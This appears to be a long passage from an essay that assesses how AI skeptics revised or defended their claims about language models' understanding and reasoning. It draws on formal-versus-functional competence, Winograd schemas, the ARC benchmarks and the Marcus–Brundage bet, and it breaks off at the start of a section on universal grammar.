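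In her February 2026 Katz lecture at the University of Washington, Bender urged scholars to refuse to use AI in teaching and research. Her slides, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (Bender, 2026), describe ways the industry treats people as less than human, such as hiding the workers who label data. One slide includes the question, "But how do I know that you're not just a stochastic parrot?" Sam Altman of OpenAI had tweeted in 2022 that he was one, "and so r u". Bender regards comparing people with computers as itself dehumanizing. Her slide on the 2021 paper lists the costs, the datasets and the risk that synthetic text will mislead people, but not the claim that language models have no model of the world. By August, Bender (2026) was recommending a newsletter on how to leave the "untenable, uncomfortable middle ground" for firm resistance to AI.

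This is mostly a change of emphasis, since the harms took up most of the 2021 paper. It is not necessarily an evasion, because many moral objections do not depend on what a model can do. If a company was wrong to take writers' work without permission, it was wrong however capable the resulting model is. Ray and Guest (2026) argue in *Contra Literacy-Laundering* that the issue is not whether language models work, but what kind of working it is "and at whose cost".

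Some of the harms described in the 2021 paper get worse as models improve. Bender and colleagues cited evidence that larger models were more likely to output personal information from their training data. They also described how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". They feared that more fluent translations would make such errors harder to notice.

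Other moral objections do depend on what the models can do, and should change as the models improve. If students should avoid chatbots because the answers are right only by chance, the objection weakens as the answers become more accurate, though there may be other reasons to avoid them. The environmental argument also depends partly on ability. Bender and colleagues asked researchers to weigh risks against benefits and to consider who bears the risks and who gets the benefits. A model that does more good, or is useful to speakers of Dhivehi, therefore changes the benefits even if it uses as much electricity as earlier models. One of the questions the Katz lecture lists for skeptical consumers is whether a system's input contains enough information for it to produce accurate output. For language models, the answer has turned out to be yes much more often than one would expect from the parrot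 metaphor.

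## Redefining understanding and reasoning

Bender kept her phrase and said readers had misunderstood it. Other critics changed what they meant by "understand" or "reason", or split one ability into several. Such changes can be a way to avoid admitting a mistake or the right response to learning something.

Hofstadter once changed his mind about chess in this way. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. When Deep Blue began winning games against Kasparov in the 1990s, he said he used to think chess required thought and now realized it didn't. He had a reason besides the machine's success, because people knew that Deep Blue searched through enormous numbers of positions and could only play chess. Without a reason like that, he would have been saying only that whatever a machine can do isn't thinking.

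Four checks help to tell a clarification from an excuse.

1. The distinction has independent support. There should be evidence for it besides the list of tasks that models currently fail.
2. It predates the result. In 2019, for instance, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, so he cannot have invented the definition to explain away ChatGPT.
3. It yields new predictions. Someone who divides understanding into two kinds should be able to say which kind a task requires before a model attempts it.
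4. People are held to it too. If a definition of reasoning excludes most of what people do when they reason, it is a poor reason for saying that machines can't.

A definition that fails the second check may still be good, since people often don't notice that a word is ambiguous until they meet an unusual case, but it then has to do better on the other three checks. Even a definition that passes all four does not justify an earlier claim that relied on the old one.

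### Formal and functional competence

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) divided the ability to use language into formal and functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as knowing that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are" even though "bedroom" is singular. Functional competence is the ability to use language to reason, apply knowledge and deal with the world. The paper tried to correct the mistaken assumptions that a system that writes well must think well, and that one that thinks badly must be a bad model of language.

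Their evidence comes from studies of the human brain. When people listen to, read or produce sentences, a network of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left, becomes active. It does not respond when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or think about what someone else believes. Logic and code engage a different set of areas, even when the problem is in words. People with global aphasia, often caused by a stroke, have lost nearly all their language, but some can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about cause and effect. Semantic dementia has roughly the opposite effect. People with this disease can still speak but may no longer know that pumpkins are orange, even in a test that uses only pictures.

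Mahowald and colleagues conceded that language models' formal competence in English was close to human level, which they said few people in the field had predicted. One model trained on about as much language as a child hears scored 86% on a grammar test, compared with 89% for people. They acknowledged that it was tempting to change the standard and talk only about what models still couldn't do.

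They found functional competence much more uneven. By the paper's last revision, in April 2024, GPT-4 was good at arithmetic with small numbers but not with large ones. Models stated falsehoods and gave different answers when someone rephrased a question. They lost track of situations, as in "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." They interpreted metaphors well but were worse at sarcasm and jokes. Small changes to a test about a character's false beliefs could push their scores below chance.

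Later models improved most in formal reasoning. Reasoning models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and were solving famous open problems a year later. Models seem to have improved more slowly at keeping track of situations. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell, Hofstadter's former student, said that chatbots write coherent short stories but often fail "in weird ways" when asked about them. Such unevenness is to be expected if functional competence consists of separate abilities.

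Mahowald and colleagues doubted that learning to predict words would be enough to give a model functional competence, but they did not rule out achieving it in other ways. They suggested that a model would need separate parts for language and thought, which engineers could build in or training might produce. Their doubt about prediction has held up fairly well, since developers achieved much of the improvement in reasoning by adding reinforcement learning. The case for building in separate parts looks weaker. In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed the idea that the model had needed anything beyond its chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers.

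Separate parts could still have formed during training. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for them in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, giving five models five formal tasks and five functional ones. For each task they found a circuit, a small part of the network that can do the task with the rest disabled. If a model has a single language network, as the brain seems to, the circuits for formal tasks should overlap heavily with each other and very little with those for functional tasks. The formal circuits overlapped little with either group. But when tested on the other tasks, formal circuits did better on formal tasks than on functional ones, and functional circuits did the reverse. This partly supports the idea that the models have separate parts for the two kinds of task.

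The distinction did better in another test. Researchers can use a model's activations to predict activity in a person's brain. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports that, as one model trained, these predictions became more accurate for one hemisphere than for the other. The difference appeared after 5 to 13 billion tokens of training, just as the model began to write well-formed sentences, and it did not track the model's scores in mathematics or common sense. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that, in a series of small models, grammar improved early and then leveled off, while functional competence lagged behind.

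The distinction therefore does well on all four checks. Researchers were publishing evidence for it by 2009, they had drawn it to describe people rather than machines, and it has led to predictions that could prove false. Mahowald and colleagues also said which older claims were wrong. A linguist who used to say that networks could not learn grammar cannot use the distinction to claim to have meant functional competence all along.

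The brain evidence is less informative about how people learn to think, because an adult with aphasia may have learned to reason partly through language, decades before the stroke. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) also objects to giving language a small role in thought, since models pick up abilities from language that researchers had considered prerequisites for learning it. *Language and Thought* (2025) concludes more cautiously that language *can* teach a learner to make good inferences, which does not show that people learn this way. Mahowald and colleagues accept some of this, noting that children who gain access to language late also develop social reasoning late.

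### More than one kind of understanding

In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute proposed a looser distinction in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*. They argued that human understanding depends on concepts, which are mental models of things and situations that include cause and effect. A person with such a model can make predictions from little data and work out what would have happened if things had been different. Such models can also be concise. Newton's account of the planets, for example, is far more compact than Ptolemy's epicycles. Language models rely instead on an immense number of correlations, and Mitchell and Krakauer thought these systems still lacked the conceptual understanding needed to use language robustly.

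But they also asked whether it would still make sense to call correlations on that scale shortcuts if they produced the same abilities. They suggested that AI might have "new modes of understanding", suited to different problems from ours. Models would do best on problems that call for huge amounts of recorded knowledge, while people would do best on those where little is known but the causes are clear.

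Mitchell and Krakauer wrote this before ChatGPT, and psychologists had studied concepts for decades, so the proposal does well on the first two checks. It does worse on predictions. As *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out, Mitchell and Krakauer did not define understanding or say how to test for it. They also allowed that any test might contain hidden correlations that would let a very large model do almost perfectly without humanlike understanding. That may be true, but it means a high score is hardly evidence of understanding, even though a low score is evidence against it.

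People usually get more credit than models for a high score. In *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell (2026) justifies this difference by pointing out that a person who is good at one thing is often good at similar things, whereas a model can excel at one problem and fail at another much like it. This is a fair reason, but it would weaken if models' abilities became less uneven.

Mitchell's recent remarks are easier to test. In the 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, she said she "never would've dreamed" of the progress since 2021. She doubted there was any single notion of real understanding (a philosopher visiting her institute had counted 25 types) and suggested that deep understanding might just mean understanding along many dimensions. A researcher can check those dimensions one at a time, for example by asking a model to write a story and then questioning it. She applies the same standard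 to people. A student who has memorized a solution but can't solve a slightly different problem has performance without competence.

She was vaguer about whether models can transfer what they learn. The interviewer, Steven Strogatz, reminded her that she had said five years earlier that AI systems could not transfer their brilliance to other domains. She replied that she had been talking about a system trained to play a video game, and that she didn't know how to talk about transfer in a model "trained on everything". Her point about the video game system is fair, but her second point would make a claim about transfer almost impossible to refute unless researchers can search a model's training data for similar problems.

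### Are the written steps reasoning?

Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that writing out steps improves reasoning models' answers, but that the text doesn't necessarily reflect what is going on inside the model and much of it is useless. One study found that 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answers. Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and performance on a formal reasoning task did not fall. In another experiment, strings of dots worked as well as words.

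One way to argue that models nonetheless reason is to compare their effort with people's. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that, when inferring the most plausible explanation, models tended to write more tokens on the questions that took people longer, even after the researchers adjusted for question length. However, *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match of this kind in tasks with made-up words. A match would also be limited evidence, because two systems may both take longer on a hard problem even if they solve it in quite different ways.

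Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that models do not reason. He defines reasoning, roughly, as thinking about something logically and systematically in order to draw a conclusion. A system that does this should not change its answer when someone changes the wording but not the logic. Let κ(·|x) be the probabilities a model assigns to possible continuations of a text x, and let t(x) be a logically equivalent text, perhaps with the premises in a different order. Then a model is approximately consistent if

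V(κ(·|x), κ(·|t(x))) ≤ ε,

where V is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of continuations. Similarly, if y follows from x by some rule of logic, the model should give y a probability of at least 1 − δ. For a perfect reasoner, ε and δ would both be zero. Nothing about learning to predict text guarantees that they will be small.

These measures would be useful, but Højer says they would show only how stable a model's predictions are, so in his view even a perfect score would not establish that the model reasons. He also describes language models as Markov processes, systems whose next step depends only on their current state, which here is the model's input text. But a computer with fixed memory running a logic program also fits that description, so the description does not rule out reasoning.

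People would also fail Højer's standard for reasoning, which requires guaranteed consistency. He takes the idea of consistency from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who are famous for showing how often people violate it. In one experiment, 72% of people chose a treatment that was certain to save 200 of 600 lives. When Tversky and Kahneman described the same outcome to another group as 400 deaths, only 22% chose it.

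In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) accept that models lack common sense and grounding, and that their reasoning is brittle. But they think a system can solve new problems by imitating a person thinking out loud, testing the results and correcting itself, and that this is enough for reasoning. People also learn to reason by copying others, and often use rules of thumb without knowing why they work. Kempt and Lavie conclude that the parrot metaphor suited earlier models but is no longer relevant.

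Their definition easily passes the check about people, but it may be too generous. They define reasoning as solving problems or producing new information "by virtue of one's own intellectual capacity", and their opponents dispute whether a model has any such capacity. The experiments with dots and wrong steps are also a problem for their view, because a model that ignores what its steps mean isn't learning from its own argument. It could still be reasoning elsewhere, since each extra token, even a dot, gives the network another round of computation. People don't always know how they reached a conclusion either.

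### Who is stretching the words?

Some defenders of language models accuse the critics of using loaded definitions. Borchmann (2025) argues in *Language Models Model Language* that linguists who complain that models lack "deep structure" or "grounded meaning" are applying standards from their own contestable theories. He prefers the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak's definition of language as everything that is said and written. Mańczak held that frequency of use mainly shapes language, and that linguists should prove an analysis by synthesis, as chemists show that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen by making it from them. Borchmann thinks language models have passed that test and generative grammar has failed it.

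Borchmann is right that critics need a better reason for a requirement than that their theory includes it. But Mańczak's definition of language as text is also a theory, and a convenient one, because it makes any system that predicts text well a model of language almost by definition. Mańczak died in 2016 and cannot have designed it for that purpose. Still, it explains less than Borchmann suggests, since the older programs that used frequency most directly, by counting how often short sequences of words occur, wrote nonsense. Borchmann himself attributes the improvement to an additional ability, treating "Anna likes cats" and "Lily loves dogs" as similar.

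Companies and AI researchers stretch words as well. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) call one form of this "glosslighting". A speaker uses a familiar word in a narrow technical sense, benefits from its ordinary meaning, and can retreat to the technical one if anyone objects. The 2022 paper that popularized chains of thought has "elicits reasoning" in its title but left open whether the network was really reasoning. LaCroix and colleagues don't assume that such authors mean to mislead.

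Bubeck used "reasoning" in its ordinary sense rather than a technical one. He told Quanta Magazine that the point of OpenAI's model was that it reasoned "like a human would", and that anyone could look at its chain of thought for the geometry proof. OpenAI had actually released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. A reader could use it to check the mathematics, but not to find out whether the model had reasoned like a human.

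### A theorem and a sheep

Suppose a model proves a theorem that mathematicians have tried to prove for decades. The next user asks it how a farmer and one sheep can cross a river in a boat that holds them both. The model answers that the farmer should take the sheep across, go back alone and cross again, as if this were the old puzzle about a wolf, a goat and a cabbage.

On Højer's definition, the second answer is evidence that the model never reasoned, and the theorem reflects patterns in its training data. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines* that individual failures cannot prove that a model doesn't reason. People fail in this way too, and nobody concludes that they can't reason. When psychologists ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say two, although they know that the ark was Noah's.

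The theorem is better evidence than a high exam score because the model cannot have memorized a proof that did not exist, but the model might have been lucky. Mitchell mentions an early program by Douglas Lenat that combined mathematical ideas and produced mostly junk, which a person had to search for anything interesting. If the model wrote thousands of bad proofs for every good one and someone else picked out the good one, much of the credit belongs to that person. If it found the proof in a few attempts and rejected its own wrong turns, a critic who had said that language models cannot reason at all should admit to being wrong. The sheep would still be a good reason to check the model's work before relying on it.

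Perhaps the model works out some problems and gives memorized answers to others, and here it gave the answer to a similar problem. If so, it should do better when the user replaces the farmer, the sheep and the river with an engineer, a crate and an elevator, because the new version doesn't resemble a famous puzzle. If it fails just as often, the cause is more likely to be how it keeps track of a simple situation.

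## Tests the skeptics set in advance

Critics usually publicize a puzzle like the one about the farmer and the sheep because a model has already failed it, so the failure is weak evidence. A critic who tries a thousand questions on a model that answers 99% of such questions correctly will still find about ten failures to write about. Failure on a single question picked beforehand is much stronger evidence, because it is fifty times as likely from a model that gets half of such questions right as from one that gets 99% right. Naming a test in advance also makes it harder for a critic to say afterwards that the task never required intelligence.

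Naming a test has drawbacks too. Developers can train a model on similar questions, so a pass may reflect only that training. The test may also measure something associated with an ability rather than the ability itself. For example, every current system without common sense might fail a test that a later system could pass, still without common sense. And when a model passes, the critic can always propose another test, which is more convincing if it was already on record. Several skeptics deserve credit for naming tests anyway.

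### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing machines with pairs of sentences in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large," nearly everyone takes "it" to be the trophy. If "large" becomes "small", "it" becomes the suitcase. Levesque called these pairs Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, who had used a similar pair in a 1972 thesis.

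The test gives a machine one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and the machine must identify what the pronoun refers to. A crude rule like "pick the nearest noun" works for one sentence and fails for the other, so it scores 50% on average, compared with about 95% for people. Levesque also banned pairs that a machine could solve by word association. This excludes a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus "because it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

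Levesque offered Winograd schemas as a replacement for the Turing test. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) write in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that success was supposed to show that a system had a reasonable amount of commonsense knowledge, could reason with it, and could act intelligently. Two of the paper's five authors, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had developed the test with Levesque, and Gary Marcus was a third author.

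At the only competition, in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58% on a set of related pronoun problems. In 2018, systems based on BERT did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Vid Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another team reached 90.1% that November.

Kocijan and colleagues admit that this went against their "expectations and predictions". They blame the test, whose designers assumed that because people seem to use common sense to work out what "it" means, a machine would have to as well. They say Hofstadter was right when he warned Davis in a February 2011 email that "very smart engineering types" would find tricks for this one kind of problem without working on understanding.

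Some evidence suggests that models used tricks. In 37 of the 273 standard sentences, word association is enough to find the answer. For example, when a tree crashes through a roof and someone has to get "it" repaired, "it" is probably the roof, because people repair roofs, not trees. Yanai Elazar and colleagues found that models did significantly worse once the researchers corrected for lenient scoring, leftover clues and answers that had leaked into the training data.

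Elazar and colleagues studied models that developers had trained specifically on pronoun problems, but GPT-3 scored 88% without such training. OpenAI found 132 of the Winograd schemas in GPT-3's training text, in a different format, but the model scored less than three points lower on the sentences that OpenAI's search for overlaps had not flagged. Neither special training nor leaked answers can therefore explain most of GPT-3's score.

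Kocijan and colleagues are right that a few hundred sentences about pronouns cannot establish common sense in general. Almost none of the schemas involve one person's beliefs about another's, for instance. But the researchers go too far in saying that a model's success with the trophy sentence is "not even guaranteed to be progress" toward reasoning reliably about objects and containers. For eight years, people had taken failure on the schemas as evidence that machines lacked common sense. If success is almost no evidence of common sense, then those failures were much weaker evidence than people thought.

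The main replacement, a set of about 44,000 similar problems called WinoGrande, came from the team that had scored 90.1% on the original test, so it appeared as that test was being solved. A better idea dated from 2013, when Charles Ortiz and others suggested that systems should also have to explain their answers. The designers left this out because they had no clear way to grade explanations. Kocijan and colleagues suspect that if the designers had included it, they themselves would now be writing about how hard explanations are to grade.

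### Chollet's colored grids

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, avoided some of these problems by starting from his 2019 definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. He argued that skill at a task says little about intelligence, because developers can produce skill by building in knowledge or by supplying enough practice. His full formula has more terms, but the central idea is

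intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [difficulty of generalizing ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)].

If two students reach the same grade and one needed ten times as many lessons, the other is the better learner.

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of colored-grid puzzles. The test-taker has to work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. In one puzzle, each example shows green outlines on a black background, followed by the same picture with every enclosed area filled in yellow. The rules require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and they vary from puzzle to puzzle, so memorizing old ones should not help much.

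Language models did badly on the puzzles. GPT-3 scored 0% and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, while programs that tried many combinations of operations had reached up to 50%. Chollet helped launch a million-dollar prize that June. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him then why the next year's biggest language model wouldn't solve the puzzles. Chollet thought that language models stored millions of small programs and retrieved whichever one fit the prompt, but could not combine them into a new program for a new problem. He thought more training would only add to the stored programs.

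Six months later OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on unpublished puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives a later cost estimate of $26 a puzzle for the lower score and $4,560 for the higher. The organizers had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3". He said that o3 had fixed the limitation he had been describing. He suggested, labeling it speculation, that o3 searched through many possible chains of thought, each a kind of program written in English, until it found one that worked.

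Chollet also took the result as support for his view of scaling, since nobody could have got these scores by putting more computation into GPT-4. Good evidence for this soon appeared when GPT-4.5, a much larger model that OpenAI released in February 2025 without training it to reason step by step, scored only about 10%. But his phrase "architecture is everything" described the change poorly. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knew, o3 was still a large language model, and it differed in how OpenAI had trained it and how long it could work on a problem. Advocates of scaling who expected progress from larger models alone should have lost some confidence, but those who expected it from more computation of any kind had little reason to.

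OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of ARC's public training puzzles. Those puzzles are meant for training and do not include the hidden puzzles. But ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without this training, so it could not say how much the training helped.

It is less clear what Chollet had said a high score would mean. TwinMind's *If an LLM solves this then we'll probably have AGI*, a machine-made summary of a clip from the 2024 interview, lists 80% on ARC as a possible sign of artificial general intelligence (AGI), preferably from a model that had not trained on material anticipating the test, but does not make clear whether Chollet or Patel proposed that figure. After the o3 result, Chollet said that passing did not amount to AGI, and that he and his colleagues had said so dozens of times that year. In a January 2025 post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, he called ARC the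 simplest possible test of fluid intelligence, the ability to cope with unfamiliar problems. On this view, passing showed that a system had some fluid intelligence, but ARC had always been much better at detecting a lack of it than at measuring how much a system had.

In 2025 Chollet also said publicly that he had shortened his estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to about five. That was the right direction, but he gave no probabilities, so it is hard to say whether he shortened it enough.

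Chollet's replacement test, ARC-AGI-2, was a harder set of grids that ARC Prize had been working on since 2022. Before releasing the test, ARC Prize predicted in its post about o3 that the model might score under 30% on it even with a lot of computation, while a smart person would score over 95%. The version of o3 that OpenAI released the following April scored in the single digits. The best entry in the 2025 competition, which limited computation, got 24%, according to ARC Prize.

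A year later, the winning entry scored 91.25%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85% target ARC Prize had set in advance. The entries ran offline on modest hardware, so the results did not simply come from enormous amounts of computation. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using an open language model. Several copies of the model write programs for a puzzle and test them on the examples, and a further stage checks and revises the answers. Frieder attributes the score to many design choices together.

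Another result casts doubt on the test. According to Faisal, a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That is higher than any 2025 competitor's score, though the network is over two thousand times smaller than the model Frieder started with. A network that small can hardly have much general intelligence, so a middling score on ARC-AGI-2 must be possible with a narrow skill at solving grids. This does not show that the winning systems worked the same way.

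### Games without instructions

ARC Prize had also announced in December 2024 that it was working on a third test, with a completely different format. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple games played on a grid. A player sees the grid and the available actions but isn't told the rules or the goal. At the launch, Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve all the games and that the best AI systems scored below 1%.

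The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time. This follows Chollet's definition more closely than the older puzzles did, because each action gives the player a little more experience. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to set the standard.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the best verified scores up to July. ARC Prize reports the September results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal reports the latest.

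| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | With the developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI had complained about this setup in July. The developer's features also preserve the model's earlier reasoning and compress long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

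Zeng and colleagues raised the same model's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35% without retraining it, by having it write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happened in the game. The comparison slightly favors their method, because they gave the model a second attempt, with more effort, at any game on which it scored below 80%, and kept the better result. Even so, the low scores in the spring clearly reflected the software around the models as much as the models themselves.

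ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should be able to win in the standard setup, which also allows a fair comparison between companies. The other setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, though, because a person playing a game does not lose their train of thought after every move.

ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people, even in games they could solve, but it reported in September that this had turned out to be wrong. With the developer's memory features, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Chollet had defined intelligence as efficiency, so for skeptics who accept his definition, this result is stronger evidence against their position than any number of solved puzzles.

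Such a skeptic could reply that GPT-6 Astra learned from far more text before its first game than a person reads in a lifetime, and that Chollet's formula includes this experience. The reply is legitimate, since it follows from what Chollet wrote in 2019. But it also makes his definition very hard to test, because nobody knows how to compare a trillion words of text with a person's childhood experience.

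The September results also complicate Chollet's explanation of o3. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the memory features even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". It evidently did not need a long written search before each move, though it may have done some of the work in its notes, and its earlier training in reasoning may have helped.

ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, and it repeated in September that the games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals. It now plans a fourth test for early 2027. Faisal reports that this test will target what the organizers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. In 2024 Chollet said that AGI will have arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Inventing new ideas is not easy for ordinary people.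 If the fourth test measures that, it may be useful, but a low score would not show that Chollet's condition is still unmet.

### Six frogs and a moving table

Marcus published some much simpler questions in a January 2020 essay about GPT-2. Given a prompt about six frogs on a log, with two leaving and three joining, GPT-2 gave the total as seventeen. Given a prompt about clothes left at the dry cleaner's, it gave their location as "my mom's house". Marcus concluded that prediction from text had not produced understanding, and that researchers should invest in other approaches.

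These questions began as complaints about one model, but because they were published before GPT-3, they became a fair test of whether scaling would help. Scaling did help, since GPT-3 got most of them right when the blogger Scott Alexander tried them in June 2022. By then Marcus and Davis had published a new set of failures from GPT-3. In one prompt, a person with a cold pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and can't smell whether it is all right. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. Alexander found that a newer version of GPT-3 got most of the new prompts right too.

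Marcus replied that the particular questions mattered less than the lack of understanding they revealed, and that models kept making the same kinds of mistakes. This is reasonable if the questions were only ever symptoms. But Marcus had used GPT-2's failures as evidence that the whole approach was failing, and they no longer support that conclusion once a larger model of the same type corrects them. New failures in the larger model don't restore that support, because a critic can find failures in any imperfect system.

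Later models may have seen the published questions in their training data. Anyone can test whether the models only memorized the answers by changing the questions, for example by using a different number of frogs or having the clothes left at a tailor's. Current models answer such variants easily, so they must have learned something more general than the answers to Marcus's list, even if it falls well short of what Marcus means by understanding.

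In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on Fridman's podcast that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that pushing a table also moves the object on it. He said he believed that no text in the world explains this, because it is too obvious for anyone to write down.

LeCun gave a theoretical reason, a concrete example and a limit that he said no increase in size could remove, so his claim is unusually easy to check. About a year later, GPT-4 could answer the question in his example. GPT-4 had trained on images as well as text, but DeepSeek's R1, a 2025 reasoning model trained only on text, also handles similar questions.

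The model might have picked up the answer from discussions of LeCun's example, which was famous by then. But that would not explain why models also correctly predict what happens to a cup on a tray or a suitcase on a cart. More likely, LeCun was wrong about what text contains. Few people write that objects move with the tables they are on, but many write about waiters carrying drinks on trays and movers forgetting to empty the drawers. A model can better predict how such stories continue if it learns that objects move with whatever carries them.

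The example was a poor test of LeCun's broader theory that text is an inefficient source of knowledge about the physical world. Answering a question about a table is much easier than controlling a robot that has to move one. LeCun later argued that a four-year-old has taken in about fifty times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have from text. That may be a good argument for training on video, but it includes no prediction of what a text-trained model will fail to do, so it cannot replace his failed one.

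### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

In December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027:

1. Follow a new film, laugh in the right places, and answer questions about the plot and characters.
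2. Do much the same for a new novel, including what it leaves unsaid.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who isn't an expert.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
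8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Translate proofs from mathematical papers into a form that a computer can check.

AI must produce the books, screenplays and discoveries with little or no human help. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses.

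At those odds, the bet favors Brundage only if he has at least a 91% chance of winning, while Marcus needs only 9%. Readers can therefore infer much about Brundage's confidence from the stakes, but almost nothing about Marcus's. They added a note asking readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Early on, the 54 people who answered Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* collectively gave Marcus an 83% chance.

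The bet avoids several weaknesses of the Winograd schemas. Developers can't pass it by mastering one kind of question, and two of the tasks resemble the free-form questions about long texts that Kocijan and colleagues had recommended. The rules allow some tailoring to each task but not a separate system for each. The suggested limit is about a million dollars of computation and ten weeks of one person's work per task. Marcus and Brundage agreed beforehand that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which Marcus had proposed in an earlier bet. If Brundage wins, Marcus can still raise those tasks, and he won't have invented them to save his argument.

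In exchange, they gave up easy grading. Caplan could settle his bet by marking six exams, whereas a panel of judges has to decide what counts as "Pulitzer-caliber". At the end of 2025, Marcus himself wrote that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, "or maybe any". His uncertainty suggests that the judges may also have trouble deciding whether a system has solved eight.

The bet was still open in December 2026, with a year to go. Prospects had changed most for the tasks closest to mathematics and games. A model that can work out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people is at least close to the fourth task, though commercial video games are faster and messier than ARC's grids. For the last task, Marcus and Brundage later suggested a test using twenty papers that rely only on mathematics already in the computer's libraries. A model would have to translate all twenty correctly.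 The 17 million lines of Lean in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis make that look achievable, although nobody appears to have run the test.

Whether AI has met the discovery task depends on how the judges interpret it. There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, and Alpöge guided Claude for months on the Riemann hypothesis, so that work does not meet the condition of "little or no human involvement". OpenAI's single-prompt results fit that condition much better, but the judges would have to decide whether any of those results changed a field.

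Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks. If the judges reject the books and the screenplays, AI must complete all eight others, including writing bug-free code and reliably understanding a new novel. Melanie Mitchell has observed that chatbots get confused about their own short stories, which suggests they may struggle with the novel. Marcus therefore has a good chance of winning, even if AI has by the deadline done things that he and most other people would have thought very unlikely in 2024.

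## Universal grammar and language models

Long before Marcus and Brundage drew up their ten tasks, generative linguists had a favorite task of their own, turning a statement into a question. Every English-speaking child learns to do this, but many linguists doubted that any learner could pick it up from the statistics of speech alone.

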